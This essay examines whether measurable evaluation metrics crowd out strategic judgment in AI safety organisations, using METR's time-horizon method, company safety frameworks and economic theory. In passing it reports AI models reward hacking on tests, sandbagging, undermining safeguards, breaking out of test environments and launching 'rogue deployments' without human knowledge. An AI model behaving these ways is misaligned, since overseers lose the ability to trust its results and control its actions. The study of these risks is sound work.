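# Why measurable narrow metrics crowd out strategic judgment in AI safety organisations

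## What safety organisations measure and what they must judge

The people responsible for the safety of advanced AI models learn about them largely through *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation usually produces a *metric*, a number obtained by a fixed procedure and used to describe or compare performance. Most of these metrics are *narrow*, meaning that each covers one well-specified task or behaviour. An example is the share of a set of hacking exercises that a model completes. The same people also have to use *strategic judgment* to decide what situation they are in and what to do about it, questions for which there is no agreed scoring procedure. One hypothesis about AI safety organisations is that evaluations have displaced strategic judgment.

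### Who tests and who decides

Safety teams inside AI companies are closest to the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Both companies have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI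 Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with such policies, most of which compare test results with a *threshold*, a level of capability that calls for stronger measures.

METR is the best-known independent evaluator, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews companies' risk assessments. It can advise and publish but cannot stop a release, and its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In a 2026 pilot with four companies, METR let any participant withdraw silently partway through. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

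Government institutes also advise. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK government's institute, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The paper also said the institute would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions or designate any system as "safe". Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before release and briefs policymakers.

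Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government recently renamed it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

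Company executives decide whether to release a model, and everyone else has to persuade them or persuade a government to act. If metrics have crowded out strategic judgment, that matters most in the meetings where executives make these decisions.

### From task to score

METR's best-known metric, the time horizon, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle, based on the time a skilled human would need to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it.

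METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. For most of them, it pays human professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Staff then connect the model being tested to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. They launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. They then check for reward hacks, runs in which the model earned credit by cheating, and human reviewers rescore those.

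What remains is a list of successes and failures, to which METR fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the "50% time horizon". For OpenAI's GPT-5, *h* came out at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

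Measuring a model's time horizon takes a good deal of judgment, such as choosing the scaffold and deciding whether a suspicious run was a cheat. But these judgments are about getting the number right, and a team could make them very well without asking what the number means for the company or the country. METR does ask, and warns against reading too much into the result. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two hours of intellectual work, because the test tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, and agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole.

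The method also requires the model to fail some tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve never drops to one half within the range of the tasks, and *h* becomes an extrapolation. This is called *saturation*, which means that models score so high on a test that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart or to rule anything out. In January 2026, METR tried to prevent this by enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). By February, the new suite was nearly saturated too (METR's *Progress Report* for February 2026).

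The estimates that followed were very imprecise. Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was estimated at "at least 16 hours", but only five of the 228 tasks take humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Choices in the analysis have also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

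A saturated test still shows that a model is at least able enough to do the test's hardest tasks. For safety purposes, though, a low score is the reassuring result, because it lets a company argue that its model cannot yet do the dangerous thing being tested. Once models no longer score low, somebody has to judge the risk on other grounds.

### Questions without a score

Even if no model came close to the top score on any test, some questions would stay open, such as whether a new model is a different kind of system from the last one. A *qualitative shift* is a change in the kind of system or situation people face, rather than more of the same. OpenAI's framework depends on telling the two apart. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens "a qualitatively new threat vector".

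OpenAI names two signs that AI self-improvement has reached its Critical level. One is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is easy to check, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, since the shift has already happened by the time those months have passed. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and someone has to judge whether a system qualifies as one. A broader set of tests might catch the change sooner, but only if someone had first worked out which change to look for.

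OpenAI's list of closely tracked threats includes only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A grave danger that nobody yet knows how to test for therefore does not qualify. OpenAI keeps a second list of "Research Categories", which includes models that underperform on safety tests and models that undermine their own safeguards, and it promises to work on ways of measuring them. In the 2025 revision it moved two forms of autonomous behaviour from the tracked list to this one. That may have been right, but scores on the three categories it still tracks could not be used to tell. The experts whom Fortune (2025) surveyed were divided over the revision as a whole. A year later OpenAI (2026) published a companion framework that also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework is meant to show compliance with Californian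 and European rules, so legislation, rather than a test result, seems to have prompted the wider list.

Finally, the danger may now lie in how companies use models internally, whereas companies and institutes have mostly timed their tests around public release. Companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes well before release, and an agent that writes a company's code could do damage there even if it is never released. In February and March 2026 METR examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assessed each company as a whole, with access to internal models and to private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge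 or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

METR based that conclusion on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, reports of real incidents and what it calls noteworthy absences of evidence. It gave little weight to tests that try to score a model's propensity to misbehave. METR's staff weighed the evidence without a formula and wrote down their judgment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for June describes periodic assessment of a whole company as "much more promising" for this kind of risk than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes public.

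METR was not the only organisation to notice this. Google DeepMind had already extended part of its framework to large-scale internal use. AI for Less Suffering quotes its reason, that such use "can also pose risk". OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level. People in all three organisations evidently still ask where the danger lies, and any claim that judgment is vanishing has to account for that.

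### Metric fixation and crowding out

The suspicion that numbers drive out judgment is much older than AI safety. The historian Jerry Muller (2018) uses the term *metric fixation* for two beliefs he finds in schools, hospitals, police forces and companies. The first is that an organisation can and should replace judgment acquired through experience and talent with numerical indicators of comparative performance based on standardised data. The second is that the best way to motivate people is to attach financial or reputational rewards and penalties to those numbers. The preface to the 2019 paperback of his book, *The Tyranny of Metrics*, adds publishing the numbers to the definition.

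Muller accepts measurement, including a police department's use of crime reports to decide where to send its cars. He argues that people need judgment to choose what to measure and to interpret the results: "Measurement is not an alternative to judgment: measurement demands judgment." An organisation can therefore run many tests without having metric fixation.

Muller's idea also needs adjusting before it fits AI safety, because his metrics measure people, such as surgeons and teachers, whereas an evaluation measures a model. METR's staff, for example, do not get bonuses when GPT-5 scores well. His diagnosis applies only if staff or their organisations gain money, standing or influence by producing scores, or if they come to treat the score as the thing it stands for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) warns evaluators about that last error,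 which researchers in accounting and management call surrogation.

*Crowding out* is narrower, and means that growth in measurement reduces the amount or influence of judgment. Muller's preface gives an example from foreign aid. The US aid agency, USAID, once helped countries build whole systems of water management, with dams, irrigation and policies against hoarding and pollution. Under pressure from Congress for measurable results, American aid shifted towards taps and toilets, which are easy to count. If the agency had never worked on water management, the lack of such work would have been neglect. If it had stopped because its engineers left, the cause would have been a lack of staff. An observer would see the same result in all three cases, with plenty of taps and no water policy.

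### Three claims

Applied to AI safety organisations, the thesis claims that strategic judgment has shrunk or lost influence, that the growth of measurement caused this, and that decisions got worse as a result. But judgment may be as strong as ever, it may have declined for some other reason, or measurement may have pushed it aside without making decisions worse.

Good evidence on whether judgment has shrunk would include records of how safety staff spend their time, and cases in which a concern without a score behind it did or did not change a decision. The published policies are weaker evidence, because they describe procedures that may have little effect in practice, and they point in both directions. OpenAI wants "scalable" evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, with deeper studies only periodically. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an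 explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. A review of the company's current policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgment with too little outside accountability, which is nearly the opposite of the concern that metrics crowd out judgment.

The claim that measurable metrics crowd out strategic judgment is harder to establish, because neglect and understaffing would produce much the same evidence. Neglect is the likelier explanation where nobody was making strategic judgments to begin with. The British institute listed evaluations first among its functions from the start, so it had no earlier habit of strategic assessment for the tests to displace. OpenAI is a better test case because its first framework, a beta version, provided for a dedicated workstream on what it then called "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on any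 list. What became of that work, and why, would be evidence for or against crowding out.

Lack of staff is the obvious explanation for the American centre. If crowding out were the cause, tests should have continued while broader assessment declined, but the centre stopped publishing its test reports as well. Elsewhere the two causes can work together, because in a small team each two-week evaluation takes time from other work. A change in staff numbers would distinguish them. If an organisation hires and broader assessment recovers, it was short of people. If the new staff all go into more testing, crowding out looks much more likely. Test saturation offers a similar check, because if testing had crowded out judgment, judgment should revive where the tests stop working. METR turned to whole-company assessment just as its task suite was becoming saturated, which is consistent with crowding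 out, though METR may have wanted to do it anyway.

Evidence that metrics led to worse decisions should come from cases where someone made a judgment at the time, the organisation followed scores that pointed the other way, and events later supported the judgment. A bad outcome alone is not enough, since sensible people with good information are sometimes unlucky. Anyone who collects such cases must also count those where experienced people were confidently wrong and a number corrected them. Muller himself grants that psychologists have documented how biases distort people's estimates. If measurement displaced poor judgment, decisions may have improved.

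## How rewards pull effort toward work that can be scored

Measurement draws effort away from strategic judgment only when people choose the measured work, and the most obvious reason to choose it is that it brings a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave economists their standard theory of this choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why employers so often pay a fixed salary even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is schoolteaching, where critics of paying teachers by test results argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that appear on standardised tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this follows from fairly ordinary assumptions about how people divide their effort.

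### A worker with two tasks

A simple version of the theory needs only one worker. The worker puts effort *x* into a task that the employer can measure and effort *y* into a task that the employer cannot. For a safety researcher, *x* might be evaluations completed, and *y* the thought that goes into whether those evaluations still cover the right danger. Effort is tiring, and its cost to the worker is

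C = (x² + y²)/2 + gxy

Because of the squares, each extra unit of a task is more tiring than the last. The number *g*, here between 0 and 1, sets how far work on one task makes the other harder, as it will if both need the same hours and attention. The employer pays a bonus *b* for each unit of *x*. Nobody can pay for *y*, but the worker still values each unit of it at *m*. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus.

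The worker picks *x* and *y* to make bx + my − C as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so that

b = x + gy and m = y + gx

Solving these together gives

x = (b − gm)/(1 − g²) and y = (m − gb)/(1 − g²)

The bonus has a minus sign in the formula for *y*, although the reward for *y* has not changed. A higher bonus increases *x*, which makes each unit of *y* more tiring, so the worker cuts back on *y* until the reward again justifies the effort. With m = 1 and g = 0.5, the formulas give the following values.

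| Bonus *b* | Measured work *x* | Unmeasured work *y* | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Total effort is (b + m)/(1 + g), which always rises with the bonus. A manager who raised the bonus from 0.5 to 2 would see the worker's total effort double and all the measured output rise. The unmeasured work would have stopped entirely, even though the worker values it as much as before.

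The employer can adjust the fixed part of the salary, so the best bonus is the one that maximises the joint gain of employer and worker. If the worker does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is b = B₁ − gB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a unit of measured and unmeasured work, and g is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose g is 0.5 and B₁ is 2. The best bonus is 2 if unmeasured work is worth nothing, 1 if it is worth 2, and zero if it is worth 4. If it is worth more than 4, the employer would do better to discourage the measured work. A noisy measure shrinks a positive bonus further, because it makes a cautious worker's pay depend partly on luck.

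Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part, and prove that a fixed wage is then best even if the worker is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check the quality of the work, do offer such bonuses. Flat pay is therefore an obvious remedy to consider for safety teams, at least where the unmeasured part of the job is vital.

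All of this depends on *g* being positive. Someone who reads through hundreds of test runs may well notice behaviour that nobody had thought to score. Testing then makes judgment easier, and *g* is negative. With *g* = −0.5 and m = 1, a bonus of 1 gives x = 2 and y = 2, more of both than the worker would do without it. So the theory shows that metrics crowd out judgment only when the two compete, which probably happens quite often in a working week that is already full.

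### Factories and laboratories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of the theory in five factories in Fujian province, China. The workers packed or finished clocks, alarms and GPS devices, or did simple assembly. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made which one, so careless workers ran almost no risk. The researchers hired inspectors to check all the output in secret.

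The study included 126 workers across nine sessions. After a baseline period, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for output above an hourly target, and another with only an encouraging letter. Half of them had the bonus first. The bonus was generous, at roughly 40% of base pay.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Defects were still rare, with a raw average rate of 1.2% in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, a difference of only borderline statistical significance. Output net of defects also rose. That trade-off looks worthwhile for clocks, but it would be a bad one in work where a single missed defect could be catastrophic, which is how many people in AI safety see their own work.

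Nearly all of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues tentatively suggest that these workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. If so, a new reward for output does the most damage among people who have not had one before. Salaried researchers are presumably more like the hourly workers.

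Earlier studies had mostly found weak effects or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in those studies could see the quality of the work, even though they did not pay for it. In one of the same factories, an earlier experiment had found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see it. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a journal paid its referees for prompt reports. The referees became faster, and their signed recommendations to the editor stayed as good as before, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. Unscored judgment may therefore survive well if a colleague reads it and knows who wrote it, but this safeguard does not cover questions that nobody thought to ask, because no one will notice that they are missing.

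*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared American life scientists under two kinds of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives a three-year grant to a specific project with clearly defined deliverables, and is not very forgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds a person for five years and usually renews at least once, and its first review is lenient. Its appointees publish an average of 29 papers in their first five years, but may submit only five for renewal.

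The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied largely on other grants, especially from the NIH. The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointees in past achievements, funding and other respects. They estimate that an appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Appointees also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than any they had written before the appointment. Their topics were newer and further from their earlier work. The gain in output took four or five years to appear, so a funder who checked after three years would not have found it.

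The comparison was not an experiment, and Howard Hughes may simply be good at spotting people who are about to do something original. Howard Hughes also gave its scientists more money, and per dollar they did not publish more than scientists on NIH grants. Nor did either funder rely on metrics. The NIH's reviewers were experts using their judgment, and in 1980 they advised Mario Capecchi to drop the gene-targeting project that later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The comparison supports the claim that short cycles and fixed deliverables discourage exploration, but it is much weaker evidence that metrics do. Azoulay and colleagues themselves used citation counts to detect the benefit of longer funding.

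### What plays the part of the bonus

For safety staff, *b* is what they gain from producing one more measured result, and probably little of it is a cash bonus. Its size is largely guesswork, because companies publish little about how they pay and promote their safety researchers, but it likely includes better chances of publication, promotion and funding. Reviewers can compare a new benchmark result with earlier ones, which may make it easier to publish than an argument that the field is watching the wrong danger. A manager deciding on promotions can count the evaluations that someone delivered. A funder who wants deliverables in the grant agreement can specify a test suite more easily than a new insight.

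Inside the companies, launch approval may well matter more than any of these. Where a release has to wait for test results, a team that delivers them on time helps its colleagues ship a product, while a team that raises an unquantified doubt delays them. Which work gets rewarded therefore depends largely on what the approval procedure requires, and a company can require a written argument too. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before a broad release, which gives staff a reason to write down an argument about the overall risk.

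Competition for staff could push *b* up. Bénabou and Tirole's *Bonus Culture* uses a theoretical model to show that when employers compete for talent, performance pay escalates and effort shifts away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. AI companies compete for talent, but whether this affects their safety teams depends on how much pay in those teams varies with measured output, which outsiders do not know. METR and the government institutes have no products to launch, so rewards there would have to come through funding, reputation and careers. We lack direct evidence on how these depend on scored work.

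### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic publishes some of its safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which gives target dates and records what became of the goals. Anthropic (2026) hopes that publishing them will be a "forcing function" that gets many departments to coordinate and prioritise the work. The review *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts maintaining the roadmap among the soft commitments that seem to matter most, but describes the roadmap's contents as mostly very high level, with some good details. If the goals do affect what staff work on, multitask theory suggests that staff will finish the ones whose completion is easy to verify and let the vaguer ones slip.

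According to the record, including Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic had closed seven goals by 19 October 2026, if its two experimental security projects count separately. This allows a very small test. The table lists the goals roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Goal | What would show that it is finished | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | A count of projects | Met by 2 April (due 1 April) |
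| Report on how long to keep customer data | A finished report | Met 29 March (due 1 April) |
| Proposals for policymakers | A published document | Met by 8 July (due 1 July) |
| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | A working prototype | Met, according to Anthropic (due 30 September) |
| Find ways round its own safeguards better than outside hackers do | A comparison of findings | Met 6 October (due 1 January 2027) |
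| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | An inventory and an analysis | "Broadly achieved", after the deadline moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Keep the training of its model Claude in line with its published principles | Partly documents, partly a view on whether checks were thorough | Retired on 19 October, partly done (due 1 October) |

Anthropic met the six goals that had fairly clear completion criteria and retired the one that did not. This fits the prediction that rewards pull effort toward work that can be scored, but only one goal lacked such criteria, and classifying the goals differently could weaken the pattern.

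Anthropic met some parts of the retired goal more fully than others. It kept its public statement of principles up to date, and its automated assessment now includes alignment with those principles as a core metric, reported for every model it assesses. It had also promised to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and to "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments, meaning to attack its own case that its models are safe. Interpretability evidence now appears in all of its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, but it did the red-teaming less extensively than it had intended. Beforehand, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability work and high confidence in the rest, so difficulty does not seem to explain the shortfall very well. Measurability might, because it is much harder to verify that someone has attacked an argument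 thoroughly than that a report contains an interpretability section.

Marking a goal as complete can also hide the problem the theory describes. Anthropic's policy goal called for ambitious proposals to manage industry-wide risks, and Anthropic counted it as met when it published its Advanced AI Framework. Anyone can check that the document exists, but the quality of the proposals is the equivalent of the defect rate in Fujian, and the roadmap includes no inspection of it.

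Some of Anthropic's decisions point the other way. In May, it put off the secure research environment by four and a half months because it thought the same people would do more good on a broad programme of security improvements due in July 2027. Staff working to the nearest deadline would not have done that. Anthropic also stopped routinely running a check on its training data that had found nothing beyond what existing reviews already caught, although regular runs would have been easy to report. In October, it added a goal on the pace of AI development, on the grounds that speed itself could become an important risk. That is clearly a strategic judgment, and Anthropic gave the goal a deadline of 15 January 2027, which it can meet by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided against one. Comparable records from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would provide a better test than one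 company's list.

### Staff with a mission

One objection is that, unlike workers packing clocks, many people who work on AI safety took the job because they are afraid of what AI might do, and they would keep thinking about it whatever their employer rewarded.

A sense of mission corresponds to a high *m* in the model. With *m* = 2 instead of 1, and *g* still at 0.5, a bonus of 1 has no effect, so the worker does two units of unmeasured work and no measured work. Once the bonus passes 1, each further unit reduces *y* by 0.67, as it did for the less devoted worker, because *m* does not affect that rate. Unmeasured work reaches zero at *b* = *m*/*g*, which is now 4 rather than 2. A sense of mission therefore only delays the effect, which may be enough for an organisation if the rewards for scored work stay modest, though nobody has measured either quantity for safety staff.

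There is good experimental evidence that mission matters. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, worked with the government of Pakistan to randomly assign health workers in 710 communities to training that strengthened their sense of mission, to performance-linked pay, or to both. Pay improved performance only on the task it rewarded, visiting homes. The training improved both home visits and the unrewarded tasks. In the journal version, Khan (2025) reports that children's health improved too. Workers who received both treatments increased their home visits by less than those who received only pay. The formula for *x* gives the same result, since a higher *m* means less measured work at any given bonus.

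The simple model does not explain why the training alone led to more home visits, because it assumes that people feel a sense of mission only about the unmeasured task. The health workers evidently felt it about both tasks. The same must be true of many safety researchers, who believe, often with good reason, that the world needs them to build a better test for dangerous biological knowledge. Their sense of mission adds to the reward for measured work. A team of such people, with no bonuses and no interest in promotion, could still spend nearly all of its effort on tests.

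## How scheduled testing takes time from open-ended thinking

Scheduled tests could displace open-ended work even on a team that nobody rewards for test results. James March and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of organisation theory, argued in *Organizations* (1958) that daily routine drives out planning. They called this a "Gresham's law" of planning, after the old observation that bad money drives out good. They predicted that people who have some tasks with a set procedure and others without one will tend to do the tasks with a procedure first, even when time is not especially short.

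A researcher who has to run a set of hacking exercises by Thursday knows how to begin, can tell when the job is done, and has a colleague waiting for the result. The same researcher may also be expected to think about whether the company is worrying about the wrong danger. That question has no obvious first step or end point, and putting it off for a week does no visible harm. The same is true the following week, so the researcher can keep postponing the question without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

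Unlike the multitask model, March and Simon's law applies even without bonuses. A company could pay every researcher a flat salary, give no credit for finished evaluations, and still find that researchers completed the evaluations but did not get to the open-ended thinking. Flat pay may correct distorted rewards, but it would do little to protect time for that thinking.

Simon restated the law many years later, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*. He wrote that managers never have enough time and attention for everything that might matter, so a major function of strategic planning is to save that time and attention for what does. In large organisations, everyday activities and crises push planning aside.

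A safety team that spends a month on a crisis, such as investigating an agent that broke out of its test environment, loses a month of open-ended thought even though no metric is responsible. A written risk report with a due date also takes up time, just as a scored test does. So the law supports the claim that metrics crowd out judgment only to the extent that measured work fills the schedule. It also implies that a strategic review with a fixed date and an agreed format would be fairly safe from being crowded out.

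### Certificates and patents

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman looked for a similar effect in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), a study of photography and paint companies from 1980 to 1999. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes the study and interviews Benner. Process management is a set of methods for making a company's work more uniform and efficient. Under one of them, the ISO 9000 standard, a company writes down its procedures and an outside registrar certifies that it follows them. The standard's slogan, "Document what you do and do what you document", would also fit a safety framework.

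The researchers counted each company's ISO 9000 certificates and patents, and estimated how much each patent drew on knowledge the company had used in earlier patents. They took a patent based entirely on knowledge new to the company as a sign of exploration, and one based mostly on old knowledge as a sign of exploitation, meaning that the company was getting more out of what it already knew.

As photography companies gained certificates during the industry's move from chemical film to digital technology, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on new knowledge. More cautious exploration also declined, as patents that relied on existing knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content were replaced by patents that relied on it for 80% or more. Benner and Tushman found a weaker version of the same pattern in paint, where companies were mainly trying to cut costs and reduce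 solvents. They concluded that exploitation "crowds out exploration".

If the same is true of safety work, scheduled testing would take time from both broad questions about whether everything has changed and moderate departures from routine, such as adapting a test written for public release to the way a company's own staff use the model.

The study does not prove this. A company that had decided to live off its film business might have sought certificates and stopped exploring because of that decision, and following companies for twenty years does not rule this out. Patents are also an imperfect measure of judgment, since managers can understand their situation well without patenting anything. Benner and Tushman speculated that process management may have slowed Kodak's and Polaroid's response to digital photography.

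The study also does not isolate the effect of scheduling. Benner told Knowledge at Wharton that managers get few short-term rewards for long-term work, and that people who have a choice will pick the short-term, measurable goal. That explanation combines rewards, deadlines and measurability. A certificate also shows that a company follows a documented procedure, which may not involve any numbers.

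The difference between the photography and paint industries is perhaps the most useful finding for AI safety. *Exploitation, Exploration, and Process Management* (Benner and Tushman, 2003) argues that process management helps organisations in stable conditions but is "fundamentally inconsistent" with all but incremental change. Testing whether successive models can help with known biological weapons is fairly stable work, and a fixed procedure makes the results easier to compare, but looking for dangers that nobody has listed is not stable. AI as a whole looks much more like photography in the 1990s than like paint.

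### What falls due before a release

Companies prepare releases differently, but their frameworks and outside testers' accounts suggest a rough order. Once a near-final version of the model exists, a testing team connects it to its tools and runs the automated tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a range of tests, including question sets and hacking exercises that a program can mark, long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and agent tasks in realistic settings such as a simulated computer network. For the results in the report, the institute usually ran each task ten times per model.

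Experts also try to defeat the model's safeguards, and researchers may study how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Outside organisations often test in the same period, which also takes up the company's staff time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. In the United States, a voluntary framework that government officials completed in August 2026 may add another round of testing. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the framework covers models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. A company may therefore struggle to tell in advance whether a model needs the test.

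Staff then have to prepare the documents that are due. They read through test runs for signs that the model cheated or deliberately did badly, and they write the system card and the safety case or *risk report*, in which a company argues in prose, with evidence, how large the risk from its models is. Outsiders sometimes review these arguments, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group then makes its recommendation and senior leaders decide.

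Testers do most of the early work, while the people with authority over strategy probably do most of theirs close to launch, when changing what to test would be most disruptive. A tester who suspects in the first week that the tests miss the main danger has no set way to report it. The risk report does set a deadline for judgment, which is an advantage over a procedure that ends with a table of scores. But if the report covers one model and its writer has ten days to finish it, the writer is unlikely to spend them asking whether release is still the right moment to look for danger.

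### An illustrative budget

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how scheduled work can use up a team's year. They are not estimates for any company.

Suppose a safety team has 20 people who each work 46 weeks a year, which gives 920 staff-weeks. Repairing old tests, hiring, meetings and helping other teams take 200 of them, leaving 720 for releases and open-ended work. Each release needs 90 staff-weeks.

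| Work for one release | People | Weeks | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up and run automated tests | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Attack the model's safeguards | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Run longer studies and read transcripts | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Help outside testers and answer their questions | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Write and revise the documents | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Prepare and attend decision meetings | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 90 |

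If the company makes *n* releases a year and each costs *c* staff-weeks, the time left for open-ended work is

L = 720 − nc

| Releases a year | Left over if *c* = 90 | Left over if *c* = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 360 | 240 |
| 6 | 180 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 240 short |

Six releases a year is a realistic pace. During the periods covered by its two progress reports for June to November 2025, METR evaluated models including four from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.

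At that pace, using the figure of 90, the team has 180 staff-weeks left, or nine weeks per person, which is about one day a week. If that time comes as scattered free afternoons between reviews, it may suit catching up on papers better than working out whether the team's whole approach is still right. The team could instead free two people from all other duties. This would use 92 of the 180 staff-weeks, but those two would be the obvious people to call on when a release ran late.

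The staff time needed for each release may also rise. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as the other's. Better safeguards are good news, but attacking them thoroughly takes more work. In the example, if the attacks took 54 staff-weeks instead of 24, *c* would rise to 120 and six releases would leave no time for open-ended thinking. Saturation has a similar effect, because testers have to keep building harder tasks.

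The formula doesn't account for a minor update reusing much of the previous model's testing set-up and documentation, which may take far less than 90 staff-weeks. But March and Simon would expect trouble even with four releases a year, which would leave the team 360 staff-weeks to spare. Its members might well spend that time improving the tests, because that work also has a clear procedure and a visible result.

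### What the organisations publish about their time

Critics have complained that OpenAI allows too little time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

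The newspaper's report gives the number of days between access and release, but not how many hours anyone worked or what they would otherwise have done. It still counts somewhat against a simple version of the thesis, because OpenAI would be unlikely to have cut the time for producing metrics if they were driving out everything else there. The launch date seems to have reduced the time for tests, just as tests may reduce the time for open-ended thinking, and March and Simon's law would predict both. A tester who has less than a week will probably run existing tests, whereas two months leaves time to follow up something odd.

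METR's progress reports give the fullest account of what an organisation works on. In autumn 2025 METR had three main workstreams. The first developed ways to measure and predict dangerous capabilities, and the second measured how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. The third, which was new, aimed to assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR told donors that it could make good use of about $5 million for each workstream in 2026, which suggests that it meant to give broad risk assessment roughly the same priority as each of the other two. The request does not show how much money each workstream received or how many people worked on it.

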